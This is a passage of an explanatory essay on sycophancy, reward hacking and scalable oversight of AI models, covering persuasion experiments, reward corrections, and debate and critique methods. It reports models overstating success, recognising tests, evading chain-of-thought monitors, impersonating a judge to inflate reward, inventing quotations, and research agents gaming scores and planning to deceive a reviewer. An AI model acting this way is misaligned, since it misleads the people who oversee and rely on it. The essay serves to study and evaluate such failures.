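Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the research task 100 times on Sol and 10,000 times on Astra. For the coding tasks, OpenAI took 54,218 past requests from its own staff, had each model write a new final turn, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. The milder category of misbehaviour includes many of the things that might mislead a rater, such as overstating confidence and claiming too much success.

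These are large improvements over one generation, and the newer model is also more capable. They are harder to interpret because, as the last row shows, Astra more often recognised that it might be in a test, and a model that recognises this may behave better. When OpenAI removed every coding task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Apollo was more cautious. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

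### Persuading better than skilled people

While scores for misbehaviour have fallen, models have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

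Ordinary participants acting as persuaders moved opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3. The AI systems beat these debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the proposals and been paid for about eight hours of research. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. None of the 275 people did better than the AI average.

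Most of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

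Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If people like these rated answers for training, they would probably reward answers that made many claims and do little to discourage false claims.

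That means a model must be persuasive to fool raters, but the experiments include no case of a model doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade, so the results show what the models can do on request, not whether approval training leads them to do it unasked. The listeners were also not evaluators paid to find mistakes, and the proposals were matters of political judgement with no correct answer. The models' accuracy varied widely, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so persuading well did not require saying false things.

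It is also somewhat reassuring that the persuasive advantage comes from length, which is easy to measure and correct for. An advantage from subtler arguments would be much harder to correct for. OpenAI already adjusts for length in HealthBench Professional, its test of medical answers, by deducting 1.47 points from a score out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

The effect of the AI conversations also faded with time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Raters judge immediately, when the effect is strongest. Delayed ratings might be less distorted, although people can forget an argument without learning that it was wrong.

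### Why falling scores are hard to interpret

Developers changed their training as their models became more capable, so comparing generations mixes the effects of training and capability. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining text to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Such changes can completely hide a tendency for sycophancy to worsen as models become more capable.

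In the earlier worked example, the base policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time and the reward favours endorsement by one point, so an optimization pressure of 1 raises endorsement to 54%. Suppose that for the next generation, the developer doubles the pressure but also corrects the reward so that it favours the truth by one point. Endorsement then falls to 5.5%. The fall is due to the corrected reward, because doubling the pressure with the old reward would have raised endorsement to 76%. A reader who saw only the 54% and the 5.5% might wrongly conclude that stronger training makes models less sycophantic.

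The 5.5% is what matters to someone choosing a chatbot, and opponents of the widening premise can fairly say that they expect developers to correct the reward. But the premise is about what happens to the errors that remain uncorrected, and the score doesn't show that.

The choice of test questions can also make newer models look better than they are. OpenAI built several of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. If two models each fail on a different 10% of prompts, a test made up of the older model's failures will make the newer one look far better, although neither is more reliable overall. OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent ordinary use, and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because the questions, graders and policies change. The scores therefore can't be used to plot a trend across system cards.

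The other main difficulty is that testers can score an answer as sycophantic only if they know that the answer the user welcomed was wrong. If a tester shares a convincing mistake, it will count as a correct answer, and if the widening premise is right, these are the mistakes that become more common. Testers also have to look for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, but none that explicitly mentioned sycophancy.

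OpenAI's test of factual accuracy is a particularly clear example of this problem. It uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and Astra makes substantially fewer errors in them than Sol. This is good evidence of progress on mistakes that users notice, but the test leaves out conversations in which a user believed a false answer and was satisfied with it.

Automated monitors may have the same problem. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's milder misbehaviour but only 63% of Astra's, the true rates would have been equal, and the entire improvement in the table would have come from weaker detection. There is no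 evidence that detection fell that far, and OpenAI found most of Astra's ability to evade monitors by instructing it to evade them. Still, a drop in flags alone could mean either that a model is more honest or that its dishonesty is harder to detect.

### A test that would separate the explanations

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to train several sizes of the same model while holding everything else fixed, including the prompts, the evaluators and the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues did this for two sizes with a simulated evaluator. To count the errors that evaluators miss, researchers would need tasks whose answers the experimenters know but the evaluators can't work out. Suitable tasks include writing software that is checked by hidden tests, writing proofs that a computer checks while the evaluator reads only a summary, and forecasting events that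 happened after the model's training data ended.

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more of a small model's wrong programs after training, which gives a result for one model size. The widening premise predicts a larger increase for a model ten times the size, with the same reward and evaluators of the same skill. An equal or smaller increase would be strong evidence against the premise, at least over that range of sizes.

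Comparing models of different sizes would require two sets of tasks. The first would be the same for every model, but a larger model's greater accuracy on it can hide the fact that its mistakes have become more convincing, as in the earlier illustration with *q* and *m*. The second set should therefore be harder for stronger models, so that every model succeeds equally often, say 60% of the time. This is also closer to how people use stronger models. Each size would need a second version trained on actual correctness, because a larger model may write more convincingly whatever its reward. The tasks should look like ordinary work, since newer models often recognise tests.

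Outsiders could run this test on open model families that come in several sizes. It would be slow and fairly expensive, mainly because people have to judge the answers, and they would have to stay equally skilled and motivated throughout. Replacing them with a fixed, weaker language model would make it much cheaper to test many sizes, but its blind spots may differ from theirs.

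## Tests of targeted data and corrected rewards

Developers who know that evaluators favour agreement can respond by adding training data in which agreeing is often wrong, subtracting the bias from the reward, or replacing human approval with some other judgement. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on small models.

### Claims whose truth doesn't depend on the user

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, versions further trained to follow instructions. The models had 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. They were shown 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest Flan-PaLM model rejected nearly all of the sums when the prompt gave no opinion. When the prompt said the user agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

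To train this habit away, the researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. They attached each claim to an invented professor who either agreed or disagreed with it. The right answer depended only on the label, so a model could not do well by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the professor.

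They also removed the claims each model got wrong when the prompt included no user opinion. If a model can't classify a claim as true or false, it has no way to predict whether the right answer will match the user's view, and it may learn to answer at random. Without this filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

With the filter, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all the false sums even when the user endorsed them, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum. The researchers suspect it had only guessed the answers used for filtering. On opinion questions with no correct answer, the models matched the user's view 4.7–10.0% less often.

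The improvement carried over from film reviews to arithmetic, which is good evidence that a model can learn to ignore a user's opinion in general. But Flan-PaLM had learned from written examples, without RLHF, so no reward model was rewarding agreement. The experiment shows that targeted data can remove the habit of agreeing with the user, but it didn't test whether the habit would return if approval training continued to reward it.

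### Automated researchers repeat the repair

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten common faults in a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. One of the faults was sycophancy, which they defined as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

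Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, got its scores on several tests, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For each test, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closed half the gap on two tests but only 5% on a third would score 23%, and one that made no progress on the third would score zero.

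For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work by Wei and colleagues. The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had not been told about. Methods chosen for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost every fault in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Using varied tests mattered because methods optimized for a single test did not generalize.

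The gains on sycophancy were still far from complete. In two sets of runs testing which parts of the system mattered, the full version closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the distance. Those are single runs on a very small model with little training, so they are better evidence of what the system can do with few resources than of the most it can do.

Another experiment is closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to reduce all ten faults together in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the model Anthropic released. This gives some support to Shulman's expectation that people would use fairly well-aligned AI to align its successors. However, the early version had already been trained on some alignment-related data, and the combined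 score doesn't show how much sycophancy fell.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor the Flan-PaLM experiment tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because a developer who repairs a model and then resumes training on users' ratings may have to repair it again.

### Needless disagreement

A model can also lower its sycophancy score by becoming less willing to change any answer, including wrong ones. Suppose users object to 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and supply the right answer whenever the model is wrong. A model that never changes its answers ends with 60 right, while one that always gives way ends with 40. A model that gives way on 10% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones ends with 86. But a test that challenges only right answers would give the best score to the model that never changes its answers.

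Wei and colleagues could not rule out this kind of overcorrection. All the sums in their test were false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. They tried adding correct sums, but their models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them as correct even without a user's opinion. Their training data offers some protection against overcorrection, since the invented professors were sometimes right.

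*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to change its mind for good reasons. The problem also occurs outside laboratory models. Anthropic found that discouraging and dismissive replies became slightly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 while sycophancy fell. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues applied general checks on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, which would not detect a model that had stopped responding to good arguments. They also point out that a remedy can make another fault worse. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains pressure from the user, which can entrench any bad tendencies the model already has.

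### Several faults with one name

In October 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported in *« Tu as raison »* that four researchers had found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement in the models they studied. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each tendency without much affecting the other two, a result relevant both to overcorrection and to how far a repair extends. The study is apparently *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), presented at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

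If the finding holds widely, a developer could reduce false agreement without making the model contradict users who are right, but doing so may leave flattery untouched. News coverage easily hides this difference. Another Clubic article, *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026), has a headline about chatbots that agree with users who are wrong, but opens with chatbots that call every question excellent. It reports that researchers have found a way to limit the behaviour. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers, companies and policymakers use "sycophancy" to mean false agreement, excessive praise and withholding criticism.

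*CoMPASS* (2026) points out that most tests of sycophancy also use a single exchange. The benchmark itself measures a related behavior, encouraging emotional attachment to a chatbot over many exchanges, which can happen without any false agreement. It cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy leads even an ideally rational user into delusion. In that model, neither keeping the chatbot from making things up nor warning the user about sycophancy is enough to stop this. A developer who trained a chatbot only on isolated false claims would have little reason to expect that training to prevent the problem.

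### Subtracting agreement from the reward

Instead of adding data, a developer can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The corrected reward on prompts that express a false belief is

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. On all other prompts the reward stays as it was.

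The right value of λ follows from the comparison of exponential averages. Training raises endorsement when m₁, the average of e^(βr) among endorsing answers, is larger than m₀, the same average among the others. Subtracting λ from the reward of every endorsing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Endorsement therefore stays at the base policy's rate when

m₁ · e^(−βλ) = m₀, which gives λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / β

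If m₁ is already no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed and λ is zero.

When endorsing answers always earn exactly one point more than corrections, m₁/m₀ is e^β and the penalty λ is 1 at every level of optimization pressure. With this penalty, a base policy that endorses the false belief 30% of the time still does so after training. Because the penalty is the same for every endorsing answer, it doesn't change the model's preferences among endorsing answers or among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary result of RLHF. In principle, the developer therefore keeps as many of the other benefits of training as possible.

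This guarantee only holds the model to the base policy's rate, but Yang and colleagues found that small open models had already acquired nearly all their measured sycophancy before preference training. Getting below that rate requires a larger penalty. In the example, λ = 2 would reduce endorsement to 14% at β = 1.

The penalty also controls how often a model endorses false beliefs but not how persuasively. Suppose again that corrections always score 1, but that 99% of endorsements score 0 and the other 1% score 5. No penalty is needed at β = 1, but at β = 2 the formula gives λ = 1.7. With that penalty, the model endorses the belief 30% of the time instead of 93%, but more than 99% of the remaining endorsements score 5, up from 1% before training. If these score highly because people find them convincing, the model misleads people far more effectively than before training, even though it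 endorses the belief no more often.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value that keeps average sycophancy from rising. Sycophancy can still rise on some prompts. Suppose the reward favours agreement by one point on 35% of prompts and correction by one point on the rest, and the base policy endorses 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 1, average sycophancy falls slightly, so the single λ is zero, but endorsement rises to 54% on the prompts where the reward favours agreement.

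### An imperfect detector

Developers need an automatic detector of agreement to apply any such penalty. Papadatos and Freedman tested one in 2024 using a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations whose weights are fitted to indicate some property of the text. Shapira and colleagues report that subtracting the probe's signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection, but they have not tested their own minimal penalty.

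Best-of-N selection is a fairly easy test because it chooses among answers the model already writes. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model and can move it toward answers the detector misses. People often express agreement by implication or by a slanted choice of facts, so the detector will probably miss some cases. In the example with a one-point gap, suppose the detector misses one endorsement in ten.

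| Training | Endorsement at β = 1 | Endorsement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 54% | 98% |
| λ = 1, perfect detector | 30% | 30% |
| λ = 1, one endorsement in ten overlooked | 33% | 87% |
| Very large λ, one endorsement in ten overlooked | 10% | 86% |

A fairly good sycophancy detector is nearly as useful as a perfect one when optimization pressure is light. Under heavy pressure, however, most of the sycophancy returns in a form the detector misses, and increasing the penalty barely helps. A developer who measured progress with the same detector would believe the problem was almost gone.

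The detector must also identify when the user is wrong. Suppose the user's belief is true, the base policy agrees with it 90% of the time, and the reward favours agreeing by one point. At β = 1, ordinary training would raise agreement to 96%. A penalty of 2, applied by mistake, would instead lower it to 77%. This is the overcorrection problem again, and avoiding it requires someone who can tell true beliefs from false ones.

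### Written principles

Shapira and colleagues see sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences that a reward model can learn accurately. They therefore suggest considering feedback from other sources. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, developers write principles and a model judges which answers follow them better.

There is little direct evidence that this reduces sycophancy. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with ethically contested practices in dementia care less readily than the other models tested. The researchers suggest that Constitutional AI may be the reason, but say they can't confirm this without details of the model's training. The experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues are more informative because they changed only the judge's instructions. They show that principles affect sycophancy, but that stressing well-meant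 values such as empathy can increase it.

The argument still applies when a model replaces the human judge, because this replaces one set of errors with another. A model doesn't get tired and has no vanity, so it may well make fewer errors. But it learned from human writing, so it may share people's misconceptions, and it may also have odd weaknesses of its own. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that even leading reward models could score meaningless text above answers by GPT-5.

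### Automatic checks

A program can sometimes test an answer directly, for instance by running code or verifying each step of a formal proof. If the check is complete, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval, and an answer isn't rewarded for merely sounding right. The argument about approval covers only training that uses approval as the signal, so these cases don't refute it, but they do make it less important. Opponents may reasonably answer that they care about whether AI systems deceive people, not about whether one training method would have led them to.

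Their answer is strongest for mathematics and programming and much weaker for personal advice, where no program can determine whether a chatbot was fair to both sides of a quarrel. A company that trains on automated checks for mathematics and programming but on human approval for personal advice still depends on approval where the incentive to flatter is strongest.

Automatic checks can also be incomplete. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues already used an automatic check as its reward, but with only two easy tests per problem, wrong programs could pass and also convince people. A missing test and an inattentive rater have much the same effect on the model being trained, and the theorem by Skalse and colleagues on hackable rewards applies equally to both.

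The automated researchers were also working for a score. They produced 1,601 methods, of which Chen and colleagues flagged 39 as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent planned to imitate the format of a sycophancy test in its training data and pass this off to the reviewer as ordinary social pressure. No attempt to copy a test's format or deceive the reviewer reached the top three on any leaderboard. Chen and colleagues find this only modestly reassuring, because the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid being caught.

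### Faults nobody has recognised

All these remedies require someone to recognise the fault first. The invented professors were useful because the researchers had the correct labels for their claims. The agreement penalty requires a list of false beliefs, and whoever writes a principle must have anticipated the problem. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public tests for them already existed, and they acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve without a test.

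*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes where this could lead. Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to check. If AI systems take over that research, then even without sabotage, their results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then train a more capable model, mistakenly believing they had made it safe.

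A defender of repair could reply that developers don't need to recognise every instance of a fault, only enough for the repair to generalise to the rest. Learning from film reviews did help with arithmetic, and the agents' methods did work on a test the agents had not known about. Both results are evidence of generalisation, but only within a fault that the researchers already understood. The people who selected the hidden test knew exactly what it was meant to measure.

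Anthropic's auditing exercise comes closer to a test on unknown faults, because the investigators did not know what was wrong with the model, although the successful teams got a good deal of help from the training documents. A more direct experiment would plant two unrelated ways of misleading evaluators in the same model, tell the repair team about only one, and measure how much the other declines. If the other usually declined too, success in fixing known faults would be much stronger evidence than it is now that repairs also reduce unknown ones.

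The objection gives a reason to distrust low scores but no estimate of how much remains hidden. Chen and colleagues suggest one way to estimate this: train a model on past generations of AI systems to predict each new generation's faults from what developers knew about the previous one. The forecasts could show how many faults surprised developers and how many they could have foreseen, but the data would include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

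## Tests of better and assisted evaluators

One response to faults that nobody recognises is to find or build better evaluators. If evaluators improved as fast as the models they judge, the widening and no-repair premises would both be false. People who expect this usually reason that checking work is often easier than producing it.

### Checking and producing

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that few people could program a robot to do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has done one. The paper contrasts this with the board game Go, where judging a move by AlphaZero, a program with superhuman skill, requires playing about as well as AlphaZero. Human approval can therefore train a robot to do backflips, but it is a poor guide to single moves in Go.

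The question an evaluator has to answer can also make a task hard to check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study of training on another model's approval, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct. A judge that finds a mistake in the working still doesn't know that the answer is wrong, since flawed working sometimes leads to the right number. It has to solve the problem itself, which makes checking an answer as hard as producing one. If the judge were asked instead whether the working was valid, one mistake would be enough to answer no.

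### The theory of debate

Irving and colleagues propose training two AI systems to argue against each other so that people can check more than they could alone. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Training rewards only the winner. In Go, the judge doesn't need to understand AlphaZero's move, because another copy can reply with a countermove, and the two can keep playing until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score.

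Their example from mathematics shows how short such an argument can be. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰. The judge would have to test about a million numbers to check this directly, so Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or the count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points out which. Alice then has to divide that half the same way. After 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Alice can be sure of winning only by giving the true count at the start.

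Under the general theorem, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems, if both sides play perfectly and have enough turns. The class includes perfect play in Go games of limited length. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because the theorem relies on strong assumptions. The question must break down into steps the judge can check, and the judge must get the last step right. The evidence must also be genuine, since two systems can't usefully debate a coin toss if the judge can't see the coin. Most importantly, lying must be harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

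The theorem also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the advantage even when its own computing power is limited. Another variant, prover–estimator debate, is meant to address arguments that are persuasive but very hard for a judge to evaluate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents to play it and reported misaligned incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

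Irving and colleagues' first experiment was much simpler. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The test favoured debate because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't invent one, whereas language models can invent quotations and statistics, as Wen and colleagues found in their reading experiment.

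### More time and more expertise

The simplest way to strengthen evaluators is to hire more knowledgeable people and give them more time. In the reading experiment, people with three minutes per question often missed answers that readers without a time limit had found. But careful human work is expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that developers typically collect human ratings in advance, so the ratings apply less and less to the model's output as training changes it.

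Developers can save human time by having people check only the automatic judgements that are doubtful. For a fact-checking task, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people only the 611 examples on which a model's confidence was 75% or lower. Each of its ten experiments took an average of 185 hours of human rating, or about 18 minutes per example. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take 30,000 hours. This selection also leaves out cases where the model is confidently wrong, which developers most need people to see.

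Extra time also does nothing for an evaluator who could never reach the right verdict, such as a Go novice judging AlphaZero's move.

### AI critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries. One critique was that a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They were also 50% more likely to find the flaws that other people had planted in misleading summaries.

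Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, which fits the widening premise. But they were also better critics, and this skill generally kept up with their skill at writing convincing answers. The researchers also measured how well the models could tell that an answer was flawed without having to explain why. They found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with this ability, so even the large models may have recognised flaws they did not describe.

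These models are older than ChatGPT. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues applied the method to code written by models. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of this line of work, critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes made up problems. The number of flaws found can therefore exaggerate the benefit, since an evaluator who believed every objection would find many flaws but also reject a lot of good work.

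Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts instead. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model argued for its own solution without a critic. In the debate condition, a critic of the same strength examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The judge's score averages its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

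| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

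The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the other three pairs, judges approved 7–10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This improvement is valuable for training because every wrong solution a judge approves trains the model to produce more like it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic problem in eight, but a critic made it much better at judging solutions, so checking solutions was easier than producing them in this case.

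The critics didn't help when they were no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The judges in those pairs also checked much less for themselves once they had a critic's opinion to read, and treated it as testimony. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable gain. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers with an added maths task, concludes that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs of models can't establish a general rule. But if such a threshold exists, AI help could fail once people fall too far behind, which is when they would need it most.

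### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments on debate. Short debates about the QuALITY reading passages did not make human judges more accurate. Debate was more successful when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that, in that setting, debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Also in 2024, a study led by Zachary Kenton found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

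The contrast suggests that the judges benefited partly from seeing evidence they otherwise lacked. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that debaters could use certified quotations from the story, which the judge could rely on. A person judging a chatbot's medical advice usually has no such verified evidence.

Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They designed the questions so that about half the participants would start with a false belief. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

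The debate result is encouraging, but it may overstate how much debate helped people reach the truth. People who start below 50% accuracy will improve if a debate merely makes them unsure enough to guess. The five human experiments averaged about 100 participants each, and with a group of that size, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support this. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debates did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

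AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pooling several AI judges, which helps only if they make different mistakes, brought no significant improvement. In some panels of identical models, judges who began in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

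### Training with an assisted judge

A critic that helps a judge evaluate existing answers more accurately may still fail when a model is trained to win that judge's approval. In 2023, Anthropic trained models to debate but did not significantly increase judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which mentions that attempt, reported the first significant increase in judges' accuracy from training models to debate.

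The most informative test so far is a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. This judge stayed the same throughout and had no access to the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

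With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model learned to fool its rater purely from approval, although the rater was another model. When the researchers asked the judge to compare two solutions, as ordinary RLHF does, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

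In debate training, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward rose when the solver's fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the key. The stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

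The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Their standard instructions told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but its reward favoured attacking every solution, and late in training it rarely conceded anything. They also discuss another group's training runs, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

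The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge given only a critique. The extra help therefore largely made up for the weaker judge, at least over this range, but the judge still became less reliable as training continued.

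It is unclear whether the critic needs this kind of training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than having none. The research group Arcadia Alignment found almost the opposite using best-of-N selection, which takes less compute than training. On programming problems, keeping the solutions that a weak judge scored highest reduced accuracy. Adding an unoptimized critic removed this effect, and optimizing the critic brought no measurable further benefit. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and the group suggests that a trained critic may become useful only under heavier optimization pressure, once the solver has learned to get past an untrained one. If so, developers could avoid training critics on approval when optimization is light, but not in long training runs, where they need critics most.

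All these results come from tasks with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at distinguishing sound reasoning from plausible or sycophantic arguments when a question has no objective answer.

### Judging by consequences

*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate an answer. Many mistakes become obvious once their consequences appear, and simulating those consequences is faster than waiting for them. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The improvement partly carried over from one task to another.

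This addresses advice that sounds good now and disappoints later, but it does much less about mistakes that consequences don't reveal. The woman who takes antibiotics for her cold will get better within a week or two anyway, and may then give a high rating to the chatbot that told her they would work. With simulated outcomes, the evaluator also has to trust the simulator. If it contains the same error about antibiotics, it will show her a patient whom the drug has cured. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

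### Ratings for overseers and models

None of these experiments shows what happens as the distance between evaluator and model grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. Each language model received one rating for its play as overseer, G, and another for its play as adversary, H. The overseer's chance of winning is

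P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about once in 11 games.

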